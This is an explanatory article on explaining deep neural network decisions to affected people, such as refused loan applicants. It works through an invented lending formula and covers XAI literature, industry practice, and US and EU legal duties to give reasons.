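# Explaining the decisions of deep neural networks to the people they concern

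## What it means to explain a network's decision to someone

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns inputs into an output through several layers of simple calculations. Banks, hospitals and many other organisations use such models to help make decisions about people. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people why a model produced its output. Those people may include a borrower who was refused a loan, a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis, an engineer looking for a fault or a regulator checking for discrimination. Much of the field's difficulty arises because an explanation that helps the engineer may be useless to the borrower.

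### What a network calculates

The smallest part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, max(0, x), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the inputs, the last gives the output, and the units in between are called hidden units. A network is deep when it has several hidden layers.

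An invented lender can serve as an example. Its network has only two hidden units, which makes it small enough to work out by hand:

Score = 10·max(0, I − D) + 5·max(0, Y − D)

I is the applicant's yearly income and D is their debt, both in units of 10,000 euros. Y is the number of years they have been in their current job. The lender approves any applicant who scores 30 or more.

Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 euros, owes 40,000 and has been in the job for three years (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3). Both hidden units receive 3 − 4 = −1 and output 0, so the score is 0 and the lender refuses. Another applicant earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has been in the job for five years (I = 4, D = 1, Y = 5). The hidden units output 3 and 4, so the score is 30 + 20 = 50 and the lender approves. To explain the refusal, we compare it with this approved application, which we call the reference case.

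Every step of the refusal is now visible, but the steps still don't read as a reason. The second hidden unit subtracts tens of thousands of euros from years, and the result doesn't match any quantity loan officers use. The first unit is easier to interpret, but it adds to the score only when income exceeds debt. If the refused applicant earned 5,000 euros more, their income still wouldn't exceed their debt, and the score would stay at 0. If they owed only 10,000 euros, the same raise would add 5 points. Even in this network, how much income matters depends on how much the applicant owes.

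In a working network, nobody chooses weights like the 10 and the 5, so there is no one to ask about them. Training begins with arbitrary weights. A program runs past cases through the network, measures how far the outputs fall from the recorded outcomes, and works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The final weights fit the data, but there is no record of why any one of them has its value. Deep networks in practical use often have millions of weights (also called parameters), and some have far more. Publishing them all would not help much. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, point out in their technical specification on explainability that millions of parameters are not usually an intelligible way to hold a model's criteria,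 even for someone with full access to them.

### Clear to whom?

A description of the network's arithmetic would satisfy an engineer and few others. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) include the audience in their definition of the field. They started from a definition by David Gunning of DARPA, the US defence research agency, under which XAI should let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems, but objected that it leaves out other purposes, such as fairness or the search for causes. They then turned to a dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear. Both the choice of details and whether they make the thing clear depend on who receives them. Their own definition therefore counts an AI as explainable for a given audience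 if it supplies details or reasons that make "its functioning clear or easy to understand".

An explanation's audience is the people it is meant for, together with what they know and what they want it for. Audience matters even when the model is simple. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think that lay readers may need help with logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes and one of the simplest predictive models. They cite work in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw the results as probabilities, and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies (counts such as "3 in every 100").

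The idea was still in use in 2025, when ISO/IEC defined explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour.

The 2020 definition, however, requires the account to be clear but does not explicitly require it to be true, so a reassuring falsehood could arguably satisfy it. The words "its functioning" can be read as implying truth. Elsewhere in the review, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an explanation as both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people, a formula they take from an earlier survey, but their definition leaves out accuracy.

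### Following a model, or explaining it afterwards

Some models, called transparent models, need no separate explanation because a person can follow how they work. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can think through the whole model and arrive at its output. Decomposability requires only that a person can explain each part of the model, meaning each input, weight and calculation. Algorithmic transparency, the least strict, requires only that the user can understand, by mathematical analysis if necessary, how the model gets from inputs to outputs. A model that meets a stricter level also meets the looser ones.

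A model can move from one level to the next as it grows. A small decision tree, a branching series of questions, is simulatable. A bigger one has to be understood in parts, and a very large one with complicated inputs can be understood only through its mathematics. Networks with hidden layers don't qualify for any of the three levels in the review's classification, although a single unit counts as simulatable.

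The loan formula doesn't fit this scheme well. It has a hidden layer, so it should fail, yet anyone can simulate it by hand. It also suggests that a person can simulate a model without being able to say what its parts, such as years minus debt, mean, although on the review's account every simulatable model is also decomposable. The classification seems to be meant for networks of realistic size, and for those it is hard to dispute.

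A model that nobody can follow directly can be explained post hoc, which means that a separate method produces an explanation after the model is built. The review lists six kinds of post-hoc explanation, and the right-hand column applies each to the refused loan.

| Kind | What the reader gets | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Generated sentences or symbols | "Your debt is high for your income and your time in the job." |
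| Visualisation | A picture of how the model behaves | A graph of the score against debt, for someone with I = 3 and Y = 3 |
| Local explanation | An account of one region of cases | Anyone whose D is higher than both I and Y scores 0 |
| Explanation by example | Comparable cases and their outcomes | Another refused borrower, with the same income and debt and two years in the job |
| Explanation by simplification | A simpler model that imitates the original | "Refuse whenever debt exceeds income" |
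| Feature relevance | A number for each input | How much of the 50-point gap to the reference case belongs to income, to debt and to years in the job |

The numbers in the last row are attributions, and how to calculate them is a separate topic. The simpler model in the row above is a surrogate model, and it can be wrong. For example, someone who earns 10,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has eight years in the job scores 30 and gets the loan, but under the surrogate's rule, that person would be refused. The six kinds of explanation also overlap. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one prediction, so it is both a simplification and a local explanation.

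Barredo Arrieta and colleagues endorse guidelines that favor a transparent model where one can do the job. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) share this preference in *Position*. One of them is Cynthia Rudin, who has long argued for interpretable models over explanations of opaque ones. A lender with three inputs can choose a transparent model, but *Position* adds that for many modern models, including language models, nobody knows how to build an interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

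Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. In ISO/IEC terminology, a local explanation describes how the model arrived at a single prediction, and a global explanation describes how it makes predictions in general. In an example of a local explanation from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), an applicant's income explains the decision if the model would probably reach the same decision for anyone with that income, whatever their age. A global explanation is meant to cover the whole range of possible inputs, and one built from too few cases can miss interactions between inputs that appear only when much of that range is examined.

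The invented lender illustrates the difference. Globally, income matters a lot, because every 10,000 euros of income above debt adds 10 points. For the refused applicant, an extra 10,000 euros of income would add nothing, since it would only bring income level with debt. Both statements are correct, but an applicant who receives only the global one will wrongly conclude that earning 10,000 euros more would have helped.

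### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your application because your income is below 40,000 euros." This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, and the successful applicant does earn 40,000 euros. But if the refused applicant's income rose to 40,000 euros and nothing else changed, the score would still be 0. The explanation therefore has low faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model did.

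In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had been confusing how plausible an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning, and that this confusion is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. They also discuss systems that train a text generator on explanations written by people. This training rewards sentences that resemble human explanations, but doesn't guarantee that they describe the model.

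Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but in milder cases too, users benefit whenever plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

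The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model. One can delete the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and see whether the output changes, or check whether near-identical cases with the same outcome get similar explanations. Each test depends on an assumption about how models work, and the tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes much the same situation six years later: nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

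Jacovi and Goldberg apply their standard to transparent models as well. They write that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. An explanation is shorter than the thing it explains and so loses something, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather grade explanations by how faithful they are than require perfection, and they want a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

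The ISO/IEC specification is more permissive. It allows an explanation for an end user to favour what the person can understand and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. It also uses "explanation" for both a rationale, which gives causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which gives information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. It seems defensible to give a borrower a few true causes that they can act on, but not to present a justification as though it were the cause.

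### What the 2020 review left open

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed several unsolved problems. The field had no agreed vocabulary and no agreed metric for the quality of an explanation. Performance could conflict with readability, since flexible models capture more complicated patterns but are harder to follow. An explanation had to be approximate enough for its audience without oversimplifying the model, which they called the "approximation dilemma". Drawing on social science research, they said explanations should also be contrastive (printed as "constrictive"), saying why the model chose X rather than Y, and selective, keeping to the main causes. They wanted explanations that people without technical expertise could use, including in policymaking and law. They also worried that an explanation could expose a company's model or private data, or show an attacker which inputs to manipulate.

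Attempts to agree on vocabulary have had little success. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tabulated how earlier authors used the main terms. Some treated "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others drew a sharp line between them. The team invited 18 experts to a public meeting and proposed a common terminology for the technical and social sciences. Three years later, ISO/IEC still wrote of "a certain terminological inconsistency" and settled on "explainability" as an umbrella term.

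Metrics for explanations have also had little success. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 44% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share had found it hard to explain results to end users. Both problems are close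 to those on the 2020 list.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not discuss retraining a model after deployment, data that change over time, or what happens to an explanation once the model behind it has been updated. They do call stability a must-have for anyone who wants to interpret a model, and say that unstable models should not produce trustworthy interpretations. They also pass on a warning that it is risky to compare a logistic regression's odds ratios, the numbers that express each input's influence, across different samples, groups or points in time, because unmeasured differences between the cases may have shifted as well. The 2025 ISO/IEC specification has headings for explainability during operation and monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation, but all three sections begin on the same page of a document of more than 60 pages.

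## Who asks for explanations and what they ask

A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know why, and what would change the decision. The loan officer, who sees the model's score and signs the decision, wants to know whether to rely on the score in this case. A developer wants to find where the model goes wrong. A manager has to decide whether to use the model and is accountable for its use afterwards. Regulators and auditors ask whether the model meets the rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues show much the same five groups in a diagram, and note that understanding the model and complying with regulation are purposes that recur across them.

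### Nine goals and their audiences

The same review collected nine goals that researchers had given for explaining models, and matched each to its main audiences.

| Goal | What it involves | Main audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected |
| Causality | Finding relationships in the data that might be causal | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
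| Transferability | Knowing a model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Relating the output to the decision a person has to make | Everyone |
| Confidence | Knowing whether the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | Checking the model and its data for bias | People affected, regulators |
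| Accessibility | Letting non-experts take part in improving the model | Product owners, managers, people affected |
| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and try things out | Domain experts, people affected |
| Privacy awareness | Seeing what private information the model has absorbed | People affected, regulators |

These goals come from research papers, and nobody had asked the audiences what their goals were. The review cites more than 100 works for informativeness and only one for privacy awareness, which probably reflects the interests of researchers more than those of loan applicants. The table also has no row for challenging a decision or for finding faults in a model, which interviewers at the time were learning was the main use of explanations.

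In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) keep five similar groups but give them clearer labels. The review had called people like the loan applicant "users affected by model decisions", although an applicant doesn't use the model. Langer and colleagues call the loan officer a user and the applicant an affected party. They use "deployers" for the people who decide to put a system into service.

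Langer and colleagues' more important correction is to the review's description of explainability as a capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". They distinguish between wanting a system to be fair and wanting to be able to find out whether it is. An explanation can directly help people find out whether a system is fair, but it helps make the system fair only if somebody acts on what it reveals, for example by rebuilding the model.

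Langer and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 things people want from explanations, including help with finding faults. Most of those publications asserted that explanations would help but did not test it. Where a publication named no audience, Langer and colleagues assigned one, mostly by common sense. The list is therefore best read as a set of hypotheses about who wants what.

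### Sorting people by what they know

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to sorting people by role. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet they need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. Ranking people from novice to expert doesn't solve the problem, because someone can be an expert in one subject and a novice in another. A loan officer may know a great deal about borrowers but nothing about neural networks, and the applicant knows things about their own finances that neither the officer nor the developer does.

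Their alternative describes a person by three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each kind in three areas: machine learning, the subject of the data (here, lending) and the wider social setting. They would call an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out relevant social history such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of their residents' race.

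Suresh and colleagues treat people's needs as a separate part of their scheme. It has two long-term goals, understanding and trust, and seven objectives under them: improving a model, complying with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, learning how one's data are used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The scheme also has five tasks below the objectives, and one task can serve several objectives. For example, checking whether a prediction is reliable helps a loan officer decide whether to act on it and an applicant contest it. The scheme also allows for people whom a job title would exclude. Members of the public may notice errors that developers miss, and lawyers or activists may contest decisions made about others.

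A lender can't tell from an application form what sort of knowledge the applicant has, so the scheme is easier to use for designing explanations and recruiting people to test them than for wording a letter to one applicant. It still corrects the mistake of assuming that a person's position in an organisation determines what they need to know.

Other lists add people who get involved after something has gone wrong. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the five groups in IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency. One group is accident investigators, and another is lawyers and expert witnesses. The paper also describes a study that sorted users' questions into types, drawing on interviews with 20 designers at IBM. "Why" and "what if" were among the widely used types. "How to be that", meaning what would have to change for a different result, was less widely used, although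 it is the question a refused applicant most needs answered.

### One refusal, four correct answers

The applicant to the invented lender earned 30,000 euros, owed 40,000 and had been in the job for three years (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3). The formula 10·max(0, I − D) + 5·max(0, Y − D) gave a score of 0, and approval requires 30.

The applicant could get this answer: "We would have approved your application if you had owed 10,000 euros or less." With D = 1, the score is 10 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 30. The answer gives the applicant a target, but the loan officer can't tell from it whether a typing error could have caused the refusal. The developer learns about one point on the border between refusal and approval, and the auditor learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

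A better answer for the loan officer describes how firm the result is. Suppose that the form understated income by 10,000 euros, overstated debt by 10,000 and left out a year in the job. The corrected score would be 10 × (4 − 3) + 5 × (4 − 3) = 15, which is still a refusal, so the officer can rule out small errors in the form as the cause. An applicant who heard only this would know that the case wasn't close, but not what to do about it. The developer and the auditor need to know whether the score predicts repayment well and treats people fairly, and its resistance to small errors doesn't show either of these.

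The developer would learn most from hearing that the score is 0 whenever debt exceeds both income and years in the job, in the formula's units. This applicant therefore scores the same as someone with the same income and job who owes 200,000 euros. The developer can check past loans to see whether applicants with such different debts repay at different rates, which the model can't reflect. The applicant couldn't work out from this explanation how much debt to pay off. The loan officer would learn that the model is crude about heavily indebted people, but would have no grounds for overruling it in this case. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the flaw hurts one group more than another.

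An auditor needs to look beyond the one refusal. The model uses only income, debt and years in the job, and every applicant faces the same threshold, but counting years in the job may still put younger people at a disadvantage. With an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, an applicant with three years in the job gets the loan, while one with two years gets a score of 25 and is refused. The auditor can then ask for refusal rates by age. But if the lender sent this answer to the refused applicant, the applicant might conclude that another year in the job would help, when it would leave their score at 0. The answer also wouldn't show the loan officer how close this case was to the threshold or lead the developer to the region where every score is 0.

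*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that technical detail alone doesn't give applicants knowledge they can act on.

### Who gets explanations in practice

The best-known evidence is *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), a study based on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations, including some 20 data scientists who weren't yet using explanation tools. Where organisations explained individual predictions, the readers were mostly engineers and data scientists checking a model before its release. Five of the eight uses in the study's summary table were for engineers. The other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none was for the person the decision concerned.

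One firm in the study supplied explanations to lenders. Risk analysts there reviewed Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, to check that the model relied on the same things a person would. Customer support staff could also use them to tell someone, for instance, that age accounted for 55% of the outcome, though an applicant could do little about their age. The firm hoped to show the explanations to applicants directly but had not yet done so. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same unusual drivers for everybody. Interviewees also withheld explanations because these clashed with experts' judgement, reflected correlations that weren't causes, or put private data at risk.

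More recent interviews in finance suggest that explanations now have a wider readership, mostly within the industry. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. A consultant who certifies AI systems described giving end users a plain reason, such as "no, because your balance is too low", and giving a more technical account to developers and auditors who trace the decision back. Another interviewee had shown a business team charts from SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. The team was used to regression coefficients and couldn't follow the charts, so the interviewee sorted the results by hand into linear, inverse and complex relationships. A third said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". The study covered professionals, so it can't show what explanations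 applicants receive or how they interpret them.

The business team's trouble with the charts seems to be common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt the output of SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to their stakeholders. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about 71% of respondents used attributions, but they named 16 techniques for producing them, so two departments of one bank could easily get different numbers for the same refusal.

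News organisations have done less to explain their systems' decisions. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with engineers and product owners at nine of them. None of the nine explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Three had internal dashboards, mainly to show editors how the recommendations were behaving. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had got in touch during the recommender's first year. A reader loses little from an unexplained article recommendation, so this is weak evidence about what borrowers want. But several interviewees either doubted that readers cared or had more urgent work, which suggests that the preference for internal explanations has outlasted the technical obstacles of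 2019.

None of these studies measures how many refused applicants get an explanation, or what kind they get. The samples are small, and people who agree to an interview about explainability are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

### When audiences want incompatible things

Sometimes an organisation would rather not explain. One of the news interviewees described a fear that explanations would invite complaints from readers and summed it up as "don't poke the bear". Another said that if readers could control their recommendations, the newsroom would find it harder to promote a story it thought important.

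A lender has a more familiar worry, which is that its formula is a trade secret. An auditor can hardly examine the model without detailed access to it, but a competitor could use the same detail to copy it. Exact answers to applicants can also give it away. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that either of two changes would have been enough: a debt of 10,000 euros, or an income of 70,000. Someone who had guessed the general shape of the formula and knew the threshold, but not the two weights a and b, could write

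2a + 2b = 30 and 3a = 30

and find that a = 10 and b = 5. Two sentences in a letter would have revealed the whole model. A working network has far more weights, so copying it would take many more answers. What the lender may withhold is partly a legal question.

Explanations can also expose other people. Three organisations interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal something about the training data. The risk is clearest when the explanation is an example. If the lender tells an applicant about another refused borrower with the same income, the same debt and two years in the job, the applicant might recognise a colleague. But withholding all explanations is risky too because, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out, a privacy breach can go unnoticed if nobody understands what a model has learned. An auditor checking for discrimination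 may need even more personal data, such as each applicant's ethnicity, which applicants might prefer the lender not to hold.

Explanations can also help people game a system. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job candidate who asks why they scored badly on a selection test. A full answer might let later candidates raise their scores without being any better suited to the job, which would make the test useless. Langer and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They conclude that not every wish for an explanation is justified, and that whether one is should depend on the context, ethics and law.

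The loan refusal is harder to settle than the selection test. One applicant who learns that the limit is 10,000 euros might pay off 30,000 euros of debt. Another might get a relative to take over 30,000 euros of debt on paper until the loan comes through. The score rises from 0 to 30 in both cases, but only the first applicant has less to repay. Keeping the limit secret would hinder the honest applicant as much as the dishonest one. A lender that can verify debts properly has little reason to hide the limit. If it can't verify them, secrecy will only partly make up for that weakness in the model.

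### One layered explanation or several

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) suggests serving several audiences with one layered explanation that combines transparency about the model with local and global post-hoc accounts. For the loan, the top layer might be the sentence about debt. The layers below would give the attributions for this case, then the model's behaviour across all applicants, and finally the formula.

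The attraction is that if every layer describes the same calculation, the lender can't easily give the applicant one reason and the regulator another. Readers can also get as much detail as they need. An applicant who takes the refusal to a debt adviser or a lawyer will want more than the letter contained, and Suresh and colleagues note that people's needs change as they become familiar with a model.

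However, the four answers to the refusal are a reason against using a single stack of layers, because they differ in more than length. The auditor's concern about younger applicants is mostly about other people, and adding detail about the debt target would not lead to it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives each audience its own kind of output: accounts of errors for the engineers who deploy a model, explanations in their field's terms for domain experts, and a general rationale in everyday terms for end users. The lower layers would also contain details that a lender has reason to keep from applicants, so in practice many readers would never reach them.

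A third option is to use one system but show different people different explanations. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for explanation systems, lets developers, auditors and domain experts each have their own interface to the same stored models, data and explanation methods. Developers get full access, end users get selected explanations, and the system records which model and data produced each explanation. This looks like the best fit for the lender, because the applicant's letter and the auditor's report can cover different questions about the same case. But the lender still chooses what applicants see, so auditors would need access to the letters as well as the model. Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the design with a tool for exploring models that combine images and language, so they don't yet show how well it would serve borrowers.

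## What the law requires an explanation to say

In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons. In the European Union, at least three overlapping laws entitle people to some kind of explanation. Each of these laws specifies who must explain, to whom and in what form, and sometimes which answers are inadequate. None of them prescribes a technical method for producing the explanation.

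### Specific reasons under US law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse in writing, and either give its reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. Only lenders that received 150 applications or fewer in the previous year may do all this orally.

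The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the regulation, it is not enough to tell applicants that they didn't meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that they didn't reach a qualifying score. A letter reading "You scored 0 and needed 30" would therefore be accurate but insufficient.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored and include every principal one, even one such as the age of the applicant's car, whose connection to repaying a loan may not be obvious. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency,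 another law requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered that score, but it must still give the applicant its own reasons.

If the invented lender operated in the United States, the core of its letter could be two sentences long:

> We have refused your application for a loan. The principal reasons were the amount of your debt in relation to your income, and the amount of your debt in relation to your time in your current job.

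The lender would add its name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, and its regulator's name and address. A less detailed list, "debt, income, length of employment", might also pass, since the lender needn't explain how each factor counted. But those are the model's only three inputs, so the applicant wouldn't learn which of them mattered. The warning about giving more than four reasons doesn't rule out a list of three, so whether it passes depends on how strictly a regulator reads the word "principal".

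The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This method suits a scorecard, a simple credit model in which each factor earns its own points. The invented network instead gives points for income minus debt and for years minus debt, so someone has to decide how to divide those points among income, years and debt before comparing anything with an average. A deep network mixes its inputs again in every layer. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, but a network has no points for each factor to compare those results with.

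### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covered how lenders with AI models use the bureau's sample forms.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. These were general policy reasons, not specific to credit models. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

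The duty still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the notice withdrew only guidance documents. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) still quotes the commentary's passages on principal reasons as rules that lenders must follow. None of those passages makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The risk of enforcement has changed, however. The bureau announced that it wouldn't prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, although other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. NCLC (2025), a publisher of guides to consumer law, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

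### An explanation that lets people object

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good. The firm told her that it had calculated the score from certain socio-demographic data, which it had weighted equally, according to extracts from the judgment published on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law.

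The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that a firm had not provided this information. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, was unsure what the firm had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

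*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, states that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. The company must do this even if the process is complex. Merely sending an algorithm isn't enough, and under the full judgment, neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court wanted a concise and intelligible explanation so that people could understand an automated decision well enough to use their GDPR rights to state their view and contest it.

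The formula for the refused loan, with its tens and fives, would probably fail this test for most applicants, even though it fits on one line. So would a transcript of the arithmetic, from 3 − 4 = −1 to the final 0. An ordinary borrower could not work out from either what to object to.

The Court also suggested that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents it as part of the requirement, but the press release is more tentative, and according to the extracts on datenrecht.ch, the national court decides whether such information is clear enough. It therefore seems safer to treat a counterfactual as one acceptable way to meet the duty than as something every letter must contain.

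A lender still has a duty to explain a decision if an employee merely signs the letter. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court read those words broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Łukasz Górski explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, an agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right might also apply when a loan officer is involved but nearly always follows the model.

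A letter that meets the Court's standard could read:

> We used your income (30,000 euros), your debt (40,000 euros) and your time in your current job (three years). A computer program gives points for income above debt. It also gives points if the number of years in the job is higher than the debt in tens of thousands of euros. You received no points under either rule, and we require 30. If you had owed 10,000 euros or less and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your application.

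The third sentence is the most awkward for the lender, because a borrower who reads that a program compared years with euros has an obvious objection. The borrower could not have found that objection from the debt target alone.

This letter is also more specific than some national courts used to require. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court each found it enough to disclose the factors' overall weights across all cases. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment. datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog, reads the judgment as requiring information about the individual case, which overall weights can't provide.

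Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its calculation was a trade secret, but the Court didn't accept this as a reason to withhold everything. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply a national law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

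The invented lender has a secret to protect, because the exact debt and income targets together would reveal both of its weights. It could give the applicant the debt target, give the authority the whole formula, and argue that the income target should stay confidential. Górski's account of the national cases suggests that this argument would have a fair chance, since courts have not given people a right to enough detail to recalculate their own scores.

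### The newer rights in consumer credit and AI law

EU member states had to apply the new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision.

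Górski finds these words far from clear. "Logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. He expects the GDPR to guide the interpretation because its wording is so similar, which makes the 2025 judgment the best available clue. The lender could therefore start from the GDPR letter and add something like this:

> A loan officer made the decision, based mainly on the program's score. One of the program's limits is that it gives an applicant with your income and time in the job the same score, 0, whether they owe 40,000 or 200,000 euros. A large error in the figure we hold for your debt could also have changed the result, so we ask you to check it.

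This is a generous reading of "risks". A lender might prefer to say only that automated systems can make mistakes. The applicant would learn nothing about this model from that, but the quoted wording of the directive doesn't clearly rule it out.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) distinguish this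 right, which is meant for people like the borrower, from the Act's other explanation duties, which require the company that supplies a system to document it and to tell the organisations using it how to interpret its output.

For a loan, the letter could be short:

> A computer program scored your application, and the loan officer refused it based only on that score. The main factor was your debt, which was higher than your income.

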